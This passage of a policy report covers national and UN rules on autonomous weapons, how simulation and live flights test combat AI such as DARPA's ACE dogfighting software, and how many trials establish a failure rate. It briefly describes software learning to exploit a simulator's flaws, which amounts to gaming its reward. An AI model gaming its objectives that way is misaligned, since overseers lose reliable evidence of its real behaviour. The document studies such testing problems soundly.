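Before the last session of the UN talks, the ICRC (2026) also recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the rest to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks. A lorry that carries ammunition is a military objective only because of its current use, which may change. The restriction would thus remove some of the targets that are hardest to test for, because a weapon would have to recognise their use as well as their shape.

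### British rules and the Political Declaration

The United Kingdom is bound by Article 36, and military lawyers at a Ministry of Defence centre carry out the reviews it requires. The ministry has a separate policy on "dependable" AI, *JSP 936* (2024). It covers everything from office software to weapons, so much of it isn't specific to the use of force. Project teams must assess ethical and safety risks and verify and validate a system throughout its life, with more effort where the risks are greater. Each defence organisation must appoint a senior officer responsible for AI.

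The British policy covers far more systems than the American Directive 3000.09 but has no comparable list of requirements specific to autonomous weapons. Neither sets a maximum rate of unintended engagements. The British policy is mandatory inside the ministry, but it is not a law, and the ministry can rewrite it.

The Political Declaration is much shorter but applies to more countries, with more than fifty states, including the United Kingdom, having endorsed it. They agree to give military AI explicit, well-defined uses and to subject its safety, security and effectiveness to "appropriate and rigorous testing" within those uses and throughout its life. If a system keeps learning after it is fielded, they should check that its critical safety features have not degraded. They should also be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

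If the hunting drone's defined use were in farmland, an army following the declaration would test it there. The army wouldn't have to test the drone on the main road, but it shouldn't send it there either. However, the declaration isn't legally binding, and it doesn't define "rigorous" or provide for anyone to check compliance.

### The UN talks

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties make decisions by consensus. One of its protocols sets reliability figures, including a rule that no more than 10 per cent of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. So states can agree on a numerical reliability standard, at least for a simple mechanism that engineers can test on its own.

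From 2024 to 2026 a group of government experts (the GGE on LAWS) worked on elements of a possible instrument for lethal autonomous weapons. According to SIPRI, a Stockholm peace research institute, the group's mandate left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. The group's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December 2025, said that states "should" ensure that people understand a weapon's capabilities, limitations and likely effects, by means that include "realistic simulations of their use in operational environments". States should also conduct legal reviews, and review any modification that significantly affects how the weapon selects targets.

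A separate passage prohibited using a weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances. The ICRC's ban is similar but also requires explanation. Another provision would have barred states from making or acquiring weapons that cannot be used lawfully, except for a few for training and countermeasures.

Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, wanted the section on reviews and testing to become the basis for legal rules. It objected to the introductory phrase "in addition to their legal obligations" because Article 36 already makes reviews a legal obligation.

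The text changed considerably before the group adopted it on 4 September 2026. The day before, the chair removed the provision on manufacture, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening duties that already exist. The chair also changed a passage on understanding, because understanding is difficult to ensure. The new wording is only that states ensure something *can* be understood. This is a loss for a commander about to launch the hunting drone, because a thorough test report that nobody in the unit has read might be enough.

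Legal reviews fared better, at least in wording. According to Türkiye's statement on the final day, the paragraph on them uses "must", where the December draft had "should". But Türkiye added that each state would conduct reviews according to its own obligations, which in Türkiye's case don't include Article 36.

The adopted report also contains a working definition, which is the closest the talks have come to an agreed one, though states may still change it. It covers a combination of weapons and other components "capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target without intervention by a human operator. The chair stressed that what matters is the system's capability, not its intended purpose. A drone that could select its own targets would therefore count even if the army promised that an operator would approve every strike. The American directive's flow chart might exempt the same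 drone from senior review. Like the directive, the definition distinguishes a particular formation from a general class of target, so it clearly covers the hunting drone.

The word "combination" could make legal reviews much larger. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari describes a network in which the sensor that finds a target, the software that validates it and the weapon that strikes it may change from one attack to the next. Nobody can list every combination in advance. Sari thinks that sensors and software that aren't themselves weapons might need Article 36 reviews, and that it's unclear whether the states intended this. Testers would have the same difficulty, because they may learn little about one combination from trials of another.

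In November the convention's review conference had to decide what to do with this work, and a majority wanted to negotiate a binding protocol. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened during the final night. By about 2 a.m. it was a mandate to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected, and by 3:30 a.m. "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

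The experts have until the end of 2028 to produce a text, and states will decide only after that whether it should be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States favoured voluntary norms. The Swiss presidency of the conference called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

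### Which duties bind

| Rule | Whom it covers | What it requires | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Parties to Additional Protocol I | Determine whether use would be unlawful; testing not mentioned | Binding treaty |
| JSP 936 | UK Ministry of Defence | Verify and validate AI throughout its life, according to risk | Mandatory policy, not law |
| Political Declaration | States that endorse it | Test rigorously within well-defined uses and throughout a system's life | Voluntary |
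| UN experts' report, September 2026 | Parties to the conventional weapons convention | Legal reviews; use and effects that can be understood | Not a treaty; existing duties still bind |

No treaty in force expressly obliges a state to test an autonomous weapon. But the binding duty to review weapons may imply a duty to test them, because a state that never tested the hunting drone could hardly determine whether its use would be lawful. This is a strong argument for some testing, but it doesn't establish how much is required. The general law on attacks also binds every state, whether or not it reviews its weapons. In resolution 80/57, the UN General Assembly reaffirmed that states must not use any weapon that cannot comply with humanitarian law.

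China and Russia are both parties to Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 binds them, but neither has endorsed the Political Declaration. China told the UN talks in 2018 that national weapons reviews have some value in preventing misuse, and in 2021 it urged states to improve their ability to assess the safety of military AI. Its 2022 proposal would ban only weapons that combine several extreme features, including being impossible to stop once started and learning on their own in ways that exceed human expectations. Testing such a weapon beforehand would be close to pointless, because it would change after the test. The ban would probably not cover the hunting drone, which has a fixed recogniser and a time limit. At the September preparatory meeting for the review conference, China welcomed the experts' report and the development of further rules, but did not mention testing.

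In earlier working papers, Russia listed tests in a realistic operational environment among the ways a state can keep control of an autonomous weapon, along with limits on targets, time and area. But it wants each state to choose among these. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of the September meeting, Russia's delegate said that existing law applies fully, that there was no convincing case for new restrictions, and that states should decide the "specific forms and methods" of human control. Russia could presumably accept a future instrument that calls for testing in general terms, but it would be much less likely to accept one that set a required standard or let other countries see the results.

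## Simulated combat and how far it can be believed

An army cannot try the hunting drone in a real battle before fielding it, so every earlier test replaces some part of the battle with a model or a stand-in. A tank may exist only in software, soldiers may play the enemy, or a dummy may replace the warhead. Officials and lawyers reviewing a new weapon get much of their knowledge of it from such simulated combat. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes live operational testing across all combat scenarios as "simply not feasible". How much a simulated test can show depends on which parts of the battle are real and how closely the substitutes resemble what they replace.

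### Which parts are real

| Kind of test | People | Drone | Surroundings | Warhead's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated |
| Virtual | Real operators, usually a simulated enemy | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Usually simulated | Real computer, simulated airframe | Simulated | Simulated |
| Live exercise | Real | Real | Real test range | Simulated |

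A constructive simulation doesn't have to wait for a human, so it can often run faster than real time. At twenty times real speed, one computer can run 960 half-hour missions a day, and a thousand computers can run 960,000. Those thousand computers would need about six years to run the 2.2 billion combinations, compared with roughly 600,000 years on a test range. But the Department of Defense warns in its guidebook that some decision software is built to run only at real speed, and that faster runs may be less realistic.

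In a virtual simulation, a lieutenant might sit at the real control screen, draw a box on a map and launch a drone that exists only in software. Testers can see human mistakes, such as a box that includes a main road. They can do far fewer runs, because each one takes as long as a real mission.

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers put the drone's real computer on a bench and feed it artificial camera images and navigation signals. The computer sends back steering commands, a model calculates where the drone would go, and the next image shows the view from there. This can expose faults that would not appear on an office computer, such as a chip that takes too long to process each image.

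In a live exercise, the real drone flies over real vehicles and soldiers but carries no warhead. It breaks off its dive at a safe height, and a computer calculates what it would have hit and who would have been hurt.

Testers also mix these methods. They might fly a real drone over an empty range while feeding simulated tanks into its computer. The Department of Defense recommends starting with mostly constructive tests and adding real people and equipment as the system matures. It also suggests flying the software on cheaper aircraft first, beginning with something as simple as a foam hobby plane. A hobby plane doesn't handle like the final drone, though, so good results may not carry over.

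### One scenario for the hunting drone

The guidebook advises using simulations that the government owns and runs independently of the developer, because a company that builds both the drone and its test has an interest in the result. For the hunting drone, the army's testers might write the scenario with help from soldiers on the mission, intelligence analysts on the enemy, and lawyers on the people and objects the drone must not attack.

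Suppose ten enemy armoured vehicles are hiding in a box of farmland five kilometres across, and the drone has thirty minutes to find them. The testers copy the terrain from maps of a real district, including its hedges, barns, village and one paved road. They keep the terrain fixed and vary the following:

- civilians: the number of tractors and buses, and whether a column of refugees enters the road after twenty minutes;
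- weather and light: the height of the sun, rain, and mud on the vehicles;
- jamming: when it starts, and whether it blocks only the radio or satellite navigation too;
- enemy tactics: parking under trees, covering turrets with matting, setting out decoys, or stopping beside an ambulance.

A computer can randomly choose a combination of settings for each simulated run, but someone with expertise has to set the ranges. If the settings vary independently, many runs may test unrealistic conditions, such as snow in a midsummer wheat field. If the ranges are too narrow, the simulation will leave out conditions that would cause the drone trouble.

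A simulator can record which object the drone was looking at, something people may have to work out afterwards on a test range. It can also record, for each moment, the drone's position, the recogniser's score for every object, the result of each hand-written check, and what each object really was. Suppose two runs both end with a destroyed tank, but in one the recogniser had earlier scored a bus at 0.78, when 0.80 would have triggered a dive. Testers who recorded only the outcome would miss how close the drone came to attacking the bus.

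The testers should also decide what counts as failure before they see any results. Failures include any unintended engagement and any attack outside the box or after the time limit. Destroying an enemy supply lorry also counts as a failure, because the commander sent the drone to attack armoured vehicles. Testers should count missed tanks separately from wrong attacks, since combining them would imply that the two are equally bad.

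### Searching for failures

Choosing simulation conditions at random wastes most runs on easy cases. Suppose the recogniser mistakes a bus for a troop carrier only when the sun is low, the road is wet and a hedge hides part of the bus. If each condition occurs independently in a tenth of the runs, all three occur together in one run in a thousand.

Search software can find that combination sooner. It might begin with a few hundred random runs, record the highest score the recogniser gave any civilian vehicle in each, and fit a simple formula that predicts this score from the settings. It then runs new settings for which the predicted score is high or very uncertain, and updates the formula with the results. A wet road might raise a bus's score from 0.3 to 0.5, and a low sun might raise it to 0.65. Neither causes an attack, but the rising scores lead the search towards the combination that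 does. The method can be used without understanding how the recogniser works inside.

The Department of Defense recommends searching for boundaries, where a small change in conditions produces a large change in behaviour. These mark the edge of safe operation, so they are good places to use scarce live flights. Testers can also deliberately cause faults, such as a frozen camera picture or a corrupted message, to see whether the drone aborts safely.

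If 200 of the 1,000 scenarios in one of these searches end in a wrong attack, the drone will not necessarily attack wrongly a fifth of the time in service, because the software selects scenarios likely to cause failures. (The next section covers what simulated runs can show about failure rates.) A failure may also result from a flaw in the simulator, such as a bus painted a green that no real bus has, so engineers need to check the failure with a real bus.

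The simulated enemy can adapt too. In *AlphaDogfight Trials*, DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) describe the increasingly capable opponents they built for simulated dogfights (close-range fights between aircraft). The simplest, nicknamed Zombie, flew straight and level. A scripted opponent recognised the state of the fight and chose a stock response, such as slowing sharply to make a pursuer overshoot.

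The strongest opponent used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which software learns to repeat whatever earns it a reward. It trained against a pool of earlier versions of itself, facing the more skilled ones more often. Once it won often enough, a copy of it joined the pool and training continued.

Engineers could use the same method to train a simulated enemy to hide tanks from the hunting drone. The enemy might learn that matting works best over the turret, or that decoys work best near a barn. But it can learn only the tricks that the simulator allows, so it can't learn to hide tanks in smoke if the simulator has no smoke.

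### Checking the simulation itself

A simulation needs verification and validation, as the drone does. Engineers verify, for instance, that simulated rain dims the picture by the intended amount, and validate the results by comparing them with live tests. An official then decides whether to accredit the simulation, that is, accept it for a stated use.

Suppose that in simulation the drone first recognises a tank at an average distance of 2.1 kilometres, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.1. In live flights the average is 2.0, but the standard deviation is 0.4. The averages are close, but if the distances follow a bell curve, then on about one live flight in ten the drone does not recognise the tank until it is within 1.5 kilometres, which practically never happens in simulation. This is why the Department of Defense tells testers to compare the variability of the results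 as well as the averages. It would also be sensible to keep some live flights out of the tuning and check the simulator against them, since a model can be adjusted to fit almost any set of past results.

Accrediting a simulator for one use doesn't cover others. A simulator that matches summer flights over farmland may not match winter flights over snow. It can also go out of date when engineers change the drone or the enemy changes its equipment, so DOT&E wants verification, validation and accreditation to be continuous.

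Testers also need an accurate copy of the weapon. The guidebook notes that companies may treat their software as intellectual property, so the government may have to negotiate access in the contract. Without access, testers may be simulating their own guess at how the drone makes decisions. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report from Congress's audit office, recommends that testers use contractors' digital twins, which are detailed virtual copies of their products. It found this practice largely missing from the policies for the programmes that account for most weapons spending. The department fully accepted seven of the report's thirteen recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one.

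An unchecked simulation can mislead in several ways. If the simulated camera has no dust, glare or vibration, the recogniser will score better than it would in the field. The simulated enemy may also be too predictable, for example if its tanks always park in the formation shown in a manual.

Software that trains in a simulator can learn to exploit the simulator's flaws. Suppose engineers train a drone to dive in a simulator that ignores the strength of its wings. Training would reward quicker dives, and the software might learn one that would tear a real drone apart.

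### From simulated dogfights to a real jet

Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, moved combat software from a simulator to an aircraft. It began in 2019 with dogfighting as its test problem. In the news report *AI and test pilot duke it out in aerial dogfight*, James Valpiani, then head of the Air Force Test Pilot School, says that dogfighting is dangerous and difficult but well understood. Pilots know what success and failure look like, and their training rules provide benchmarks for the software.

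ACE's preliminary contest, the AlphaDogfight Trials, ended in August 2020. Eight teams entered software that flew simulated F-16 fighters. The winning program, from the small company Heron Systems, then won all five fights against an experienced F-16 pilot who wore a virtual-reality headset. According to DeMay and colleagues, who ran the contest, it won mainly through quick and very accurate gun attacks as the aircraft met. The pilot manoeuvred aggressively to prolong the last fight, and only in that one survived the first passes.

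The result showed that software could learn to fight well in this simulator, but the simulator left out some of what makes a real gun attack hard. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes the rules from the point of view of the runner-up, Lockheed Martin's team. The software received the opponent's exact position, speed and orientation, with no sensor noise. An aircraft took damage whenever it was between 500 and 3,000 feet away inside a narrow cone in front of its opponent's nose, with no bullets simulated. Damage built up faster at shorter distances, and twice as fast at 500 feet as at 1,750 feet.

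These rules rewarded precise aim at close range, which suits software that is given its opponent's exact position. An aircraft lost only if it took too much damage or fell below 1,000 feet, so the scoring didn't penalize a near-collision. DeMay and colleagues acknowledge that perfect information was unrealistic. The organizers had tried to give the pilot the same information, but a person reading it from a display can't use it as precisely as software that receives the numbers directly.

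Pope and colleagues also found that the same software could win a fight on one kind of graphics chip and lose the identical fight on another. The chips' outputs differed by about one part in a million, perhaps because the chips rounded numbers differently. The software chose its controls fifty times a second, so over a fight of up to five minutes these differences could grow large enough to change the winner. The team reduced the problem by cutting the numbers to fewer decimal places during training. This is a good reason to test the hunting drone on the computer it will carry.

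ACE next moved to the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 modified to imitate other aircraft and fly under software control. DARPA had planned to try the software on small drones first but skipped that stage, which saved a year or more, according to its *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). In December 2022, software from four teams flew the jet against simulated opponents with simulated weapons. The programme manager, Ryan Hefron, reported no major problems but "some differences" from the simulated results.

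Other accounts describe more of what had to change. Hefron told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the software had consistently beaten human pilots in simulation, but that the simulations had no rule against overloading the aircraft's structure. Engineers added one before the live flights. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* (2025), written by one of the companies involved, says that simulation and real flight did not match exactly. On early flights, pilots found the software too aggressive as it closed in to shoot. They suggested a rule that tied its closing speed to its distance from the target, and the company reports that training with this rule immediately improved precision and safety.

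Both corrections address dangers that matter to a pilot and that the simulations handled badly. Engineers could have added either rule earlier, but people often leave what they take for granted out of a model. Experienced pilots presumably find it too obvious to mention that an aircraft should not break itself or rush at another.

In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a real F-16 with a human pilot. Kohler (2024) reports in an official account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, that the teams began with defensive manoeuvres before moving on to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could disconnect the software but never had to during the dogfights. According to Shield AI, the limits on the tests included a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and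 a separation of at least 1,000 feet between aircraft.

The programme made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, according to DefenseScoop (2024), though Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that all 21 came before the dogfights. Kohler adds that the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the flights, which averages nearly 5,000 lines per flight. The quick changes helped the engineers learn, but they also made a good result on an early flight weaker evidence about the software that flew later.

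The public also does not know how well the simulator predicted the outcome of real fights. Shield AI says that its software was expected to win more than 90 per cent of fights that it started with an advantage, and to lose fewer than 10 per cent of those that it started on the defensive. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that officials declined to say how often the X-62A won, so readers cannot check how much of that skill carried over to a real aircraft. The flights are good evidence of safe testing, which Hefron said was their purpose, but poor public evidence that the software fights better than a person in the air.

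The ACE tests also provide little evidence about choosing targets. The hunting drone's hardest task is to tell a tank from a bus, while the ACE software only had to outmanoeuvre an opponent that people had already chosen. Engineers understand the physics of flight well, and Pope and colleagues describe the contest's flight model as generally considered very accurate, but real flight still differed from the simulation. The gap between simulated and real camera images of a cluttered road is probably wider.

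### Combat aircraft tests in 2025 and 2026

In later tests, engineers have tried to make the move from simulation to flight faster and easier to measure. In the Have Remy project, Lockheed Martin and students at the Test Pilot School trained software to help the X-62A evade missiles. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) reports that the software trained on billions of simulated missions within hours. Engineers then tested corrections in simulation and sent them to the aircraft, also within hours.

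According to Aerospace America, the team trained the software in many slightly different simulated worlds, hoping that the real aircraft's behaviour would fall somewhere within that range. The best versions moved up from simple simulators to more detailed ones, and at least five reached the final half-dozen flights. The project also tried software that measured how closely behaviour in flight matched behaviour in simulation. Results from such software would directly test a simulator.

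Lockheed Martin says that the flights covered more than 100 planned trials and demonstrated "robust sim-to-real transfer". That is encouraging, but The Aviationist's account gives no success rate. The missiles were presumably simulated, since people were aboard the jet. If so, the flights could show that the real aircraft manoeuvred as predicted, but any conclusion that those manoeuvres would defeat a real missile still depended on the accuracy of the missile model.

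*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports September 2024 flights that tested Guardrails, a safety layer on the X-62A. The layer is meant to keep an aircraft within set limits whatever commands it receives. It passed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. But because a person was flying, the tests didn't show how the layer would perform against a learning program that had found an unusual way to push against it.

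In July 2026 DARPA (2026) announced that software had flown an ordinary F-16 fitted with a conversion kit, with a pilot aboard who could take back control with a switch. Several of these aircraft will fly in tests of combat beyond visual range, eventually with several aircraft at once. Such fights are harder to simulate, because the software must rely on incomplete sensor information and the aircraft affect one another's choices. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) notes that research on reinforcement learning for these longer-range fights still mostly covers one-against-one engagements. In DARPA's announcement, Valpiani says that "many hard questions remain" about the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI.

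### When to believe a simulated result

Simulation is most useful for conditions that testers can't create safely or affordably. Testers shouldn't fly an armed drone over real refugees to see whether it attacks them, and jamming satellite navigation over a wide area could endanger civilian aircraft. A foreign satellite or radio receiver might observe a live trial of a secret countermeasure, but not a simulation on a closed computer network. Testers can also run the same battle twice, replacing only a bus with a lorry, to learn what caused a wrong attack. After a software update, they can repeat thousands of old scenarios overnight.

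However, simulation is hardest to validate in the conditions where it is most needed. If no drone has ever flown over fleeing refugees, there are no live results to compare with the simulated ones. Engineers can check some parts separately, for example by comparing the camera model with photographs of real crowds or testing the drone's radio against jamming in a shielded room. But they would still not know whether those parts behaved correctly together, or how a frightened crowd would move when it heard the drone.

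Defenders of simulation can reply that engineers routinely rely on untested combinations, and that airlines train pilots for emergencies nobody would stage with a real airliner. This argument is fair for the drone's flight, which engineers can calculate from physics, but less convincing for the recogniser. Running more simulations wouldn't help, because every run with the same unrealistic camera model would share the same mistake.

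A simulated failure is therefore often more useful than a simulated success. If the search finds that the drone attacks buses on wet roads at dusk, testers can park an empty bus on a wet road and check with a few flights. If the drone does well in a simulated blizzard, they can't tell whether the drone is good or the blizzard is too easy until they compare the simulation with real snow. The Department of Defense treats simulation as a complement to live testing, not a replacement. A lawyer asked to approve the drone for winter use after summer trials could reasonably refuse because of failures in simulated snow, but would need some flights in real snow before relying on simulated successes.

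## How many tests are enough

Live test flights of a drone are slow and costly, so testers have to decide how many to make. The calculation is simple if conditions never change, but much harder if the drone will fight in conditions that differ from those of the tests.

### Flights without a failure

Suppose a failure means that the hunting drone makes an unintended engagement during a mission, and call the chance of this p. The chance that one mission passes without a failure is 1 − p, and the chance that n missions in a row do so is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who want 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below p choose n so that a drone with a rate of p would achieve a clean record at most 5 per cent of the time:

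(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

To show a failure rate below 1 in 100, testers need 299 flights without a failure. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000, they need 2,995, or about 300 days at ten flights a day. The number of flights needed is roughly three divided by the failure rate. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), the automated-driving standard ISO 21448 uses essentially the same rule to decide how far a car must drive without a hazardous event.

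The 95 per cent means that a drone that isn't good enough has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. It isn't the probability that a drone that passes is good enough.

The test is also hard on good drones. One that fails in 1 mission in 2,000 is twice as good as the limit of 1 in 1,000, but has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 2,995 flights without a failure. Testers can instead plan to tolerate a failure. They then need enough flights that a drone at the limit would have no more than one failure at most 5 per cent of the time:

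(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

For a limit of 1 in 1,000, this takes about 4,740 flights, so a single failure adds nearly 1,750.

| Failures allowed | Flights needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 2,000 | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | about 6,290 | 39% | 97% |

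Testers have to choose a row before they start. If they plan for no failures, see one, and then extend the trial to 4,740 flights, a drone whose failure rate is exactly at the limit gets a second chance to pass, which raises its overall probability of passing from 5 per cent to about 7.6 per cent.

Testers also need to record what kind of failure occurred. Suppose 5,000 flights produce four errors. If all four were missed tanks, the testers have seen no wrong attacks and can be 95 per cent confident that the rate of wrong attacks is below 0.06 per cent. If all four were attacks on buses, they can be equally confident only that the rate is below about 0.18 per cent. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) found that when records count errors without distinguishing false alarms from misses, even assessors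 who try to use them cautiously may reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

### What the calculation assumes

The formula assumes that flights are independent, that the drone doesn't change during the trial, and that the test conditions are a fair sample of the conditions of use.

Flights are not independent if they share a cause of failure. Suppose testers always launch ten drones together at the same vehicles. The drones have the same recogniser and see nearly the same scene, so they may all succeed or all fail. If they always do, 3,000 flights amount to only 300 trials, which is enough to show a failure rate below 1 in 100 but not below 1 in 1,000. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, note that failures often cluster because a system enters difficult conditions and stays in them for a while. They developed a way to include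 doubts about independence in the calculation. They also found that a perfect record can sometimes justify less confidence than a record with a few failures, because a few isolated failures are at least some evidence that failures don't come in clusters, which a perfect record doesn't provide.

The second assumption fails if engineers retrain the recogniser after flight 2,000, because the remaining flights test a somewhat different drone. The Department of Defense suggests plotting failures over time to see whether a system is improving and to predict when it will be good enough. These curves help with planning, but the department warns that most of the models behind them don't account for changes in the environment.

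War is most likely to break the third assumption. Suppose the drone fails in 0.1 per cent of missions in routine conditions and 5 per cent of missions under jamming. If 95 per cent of the test flights are routine and 5 per cent are jammed, the expected failure rate is:

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 5% = 0.345%

If the enemy then jams half of all missions, the rate becomes:

0.50 × 0.1% + 0.50 × 5% = 2.55%

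The drone now fails more than seven times as often, although the drone and its performance in each condition are unchanged. More flights in the original mix would only make the 0.345 per cent estimate more precise.

The remedy is to report the two rates separately, so that the army can recalculate the total for any mix it expects. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, calculate the overall failure rate for self-driving cars in the same way, multiplying the rate in each type of scenario by how often that scenario occurs and adding the results. But each rate then needs its own sample. A trial of 2,995 flights in the 95-to-5 mix includes about 150 jammed flights. Even if all 150 succeeded, they would show only that the failure rate under jamming was below 2 per cent.

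Conditions on a civilian road change gradually, but an enemy can choose how often to jam, and will jam more if it learns that jamming works. Planning around the worst rate, 5 per cent, might therefore be safer, because no mix of these two conditions can exceed it. An army may also send the drone on missions that nobody planned for. The Department of Defense gives the example of a surveillance aircraft that navigates by satellite and was designed for a low-intensity conflict, but has to operate in a major war where satellite navigation is unavailable. The tests might include no flights in the new condition, so the testers would have no rate to put into the sum.

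### Covering the combinations

Jamming is only one factor. Ten factors with four settings each, such as four levels of light or four kinds of terrain, make 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, far too many to test in flight.

Designed experiments reduce this number by changing several factors from flight to flight according to a plan. If testers limit each of the ten factors to two settings, there are 1,024 combinations, but a standard design uses only 32. Each factor is at one setting in 16 flights and at the other in the remaining 16, and the settings of the other factors are split evenly within each group. The difference between the two groups' average results estimates that factor's effect. All 32 flights contribute to all ten estimates, which makes this design much more efficient than changing one factor at a time.

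However, 32 flights can't separate every effect. The plan can't distinguish the combined effect of some pairs of factors from that of other pairs, so if the drone does badly, testers may not know whether rain with low light or jamming with tree cover was responsible. A design with 128 flights can separate the pairs, provided that effects involving three or more factors are small. Two settings per factor may also be too few if the drone copes well at noon and at night but badly at dusk. A designed experiment works best with a measurement that varies from flight to flight, such as the recogniser's score for a bus. If testers record only whether the drone attacked the bus, and it almost never does, they have little to compare.

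Pairwise coverage has the more modest aim of trying every pair of settings at least once. Ten factors with four settings each have 720 such pairs. Each flight covers 45 of them, and about 30 well-chosen flights can cover them all. The Department of Defense's 2024 manual on operational testing lists combinatorial testing, the family of methods that includes pairwise coverage, among the techniques testers should use.

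This can miss the earlier failure in which the drone attacks a bus only with a low sun, a wet road and a hedge in the way. These four flights cover every pair of settings:

| Flight | Low sun | Wet road | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No |

None of the flights combines all three conditions, so the drone would pass. Testers could instead cover every combination of three settings, but for the ten-factor problem that would take at least 64 flights, and probably more than a hundred. Some failures might occur only when four conditions combine. A single flight can also miss an intermittent failure in the conditions it covers.

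Coverage doesn't provide a failure rate either. As Zhao and colleagues point out, testers can reach 100 per cent coverage on some measure and still not know how much risk remains, because the measure doesn't reflect how often each condition occurs in use. They also argue that finding more faults doesn't necessarily make a system much safer. In a study of large IBM systems, more than 60 per cent of faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing many of those could matter less than fixing one fault that causes failures often. For a weapon, though, a fault's rarity is less reassuring, because an enemy may deliberately recreate the conditions that trigger it.

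### Oversampling the hard cases

Importance sampling lets testers estimate a failure rate while testing mostly in difficult conditions. They run difficult cases more often than they occur in use, then give those results less weight to compensate.

In the bus example, the low sun, wet road and hedge occur together in 1 mission in 1,000, but testers might include this combination in 500 of 1,000 simulated runs. The combination is then 500 times as common in testing as in use, so each failure counts as 1/500 of a failure. If the drone attacks the bus in 100 of those 500 runs, the estimated failure rate from this cause is 100/500, or 0.2, per 1,000 missions, which is 1 in 5,000.

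This covers only the failures that the testers knew to look for. The other 500 runs represent all ordinary missions, and even if none of them fails, the testers can conclude only that the failure rate in such missions is below 0.6 per cent. In a fast simulator, testers can do far more runs of both kinds.

The weights are a more serious problem, because testers need to know how often the difficult conditions will occur. If an enemy learned of the weakness and moved its vehicles mostly at dusk on wet, hedged roads, those conditions might occur together in 1 mission in 20. The same test results would then imply a failure rate of 1 in 100. Salako and Muhammad note that such methods typically also need a validated simulation or very detailed data.

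### Combining simulated and live results

The simplest way to combine results from 100,000 simulated missions and 500 live ones is to add them together, but this can hide a serious problem. Suppose the drone fails 20 times in simulation, a rate of 0.02 per cent, and twice in live flights, a rate of 0.4 per cent. The combined rate is 22 in 100,500, or about 0.022 per cent. The live rate is twenty times the simulated one but has almost no effect on the total. If the true rate were 0.02 per cent, two or more failures in 500 flights would happen only about once in 200 such trials, so the more likely explanation is that the simulator is too easy.

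Bayesian statistics offers a more careful method. Testers begin with a probability based on what they already know, then update it with each live result. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) developed a cautious version for self-driving cars, in which assessors state only beliefs they can defend and assume the worst about everything else.

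For the hunting drone, simulation and design checks might make testers 90 per cent confident that it fails in no more than 1 mission in 10,000. They have no firm view of the failure rate in the other 10 per cent of cases, so they assume it is just over the limit of 1 in 1,000, where an unacceptable drone is hardest to detect. A flight without a failure is slightly more likely if the drone meets the limit than if it doesn't, so each one raises the testers' confidence that it does. After 830 such flights, that confidence reaches 95 per cent. If they had started with only 10 per cent confidence, they would have needed about 5,710 flights.

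The simulation therefore saves more than 2,000 of the 2,995 flights in the standard test, but only if the 90 per cent starting point was justified. If the simulator overstated performance and the starting point should have been 50 per cent, the same 830 flights support only 68 per cent confidence.

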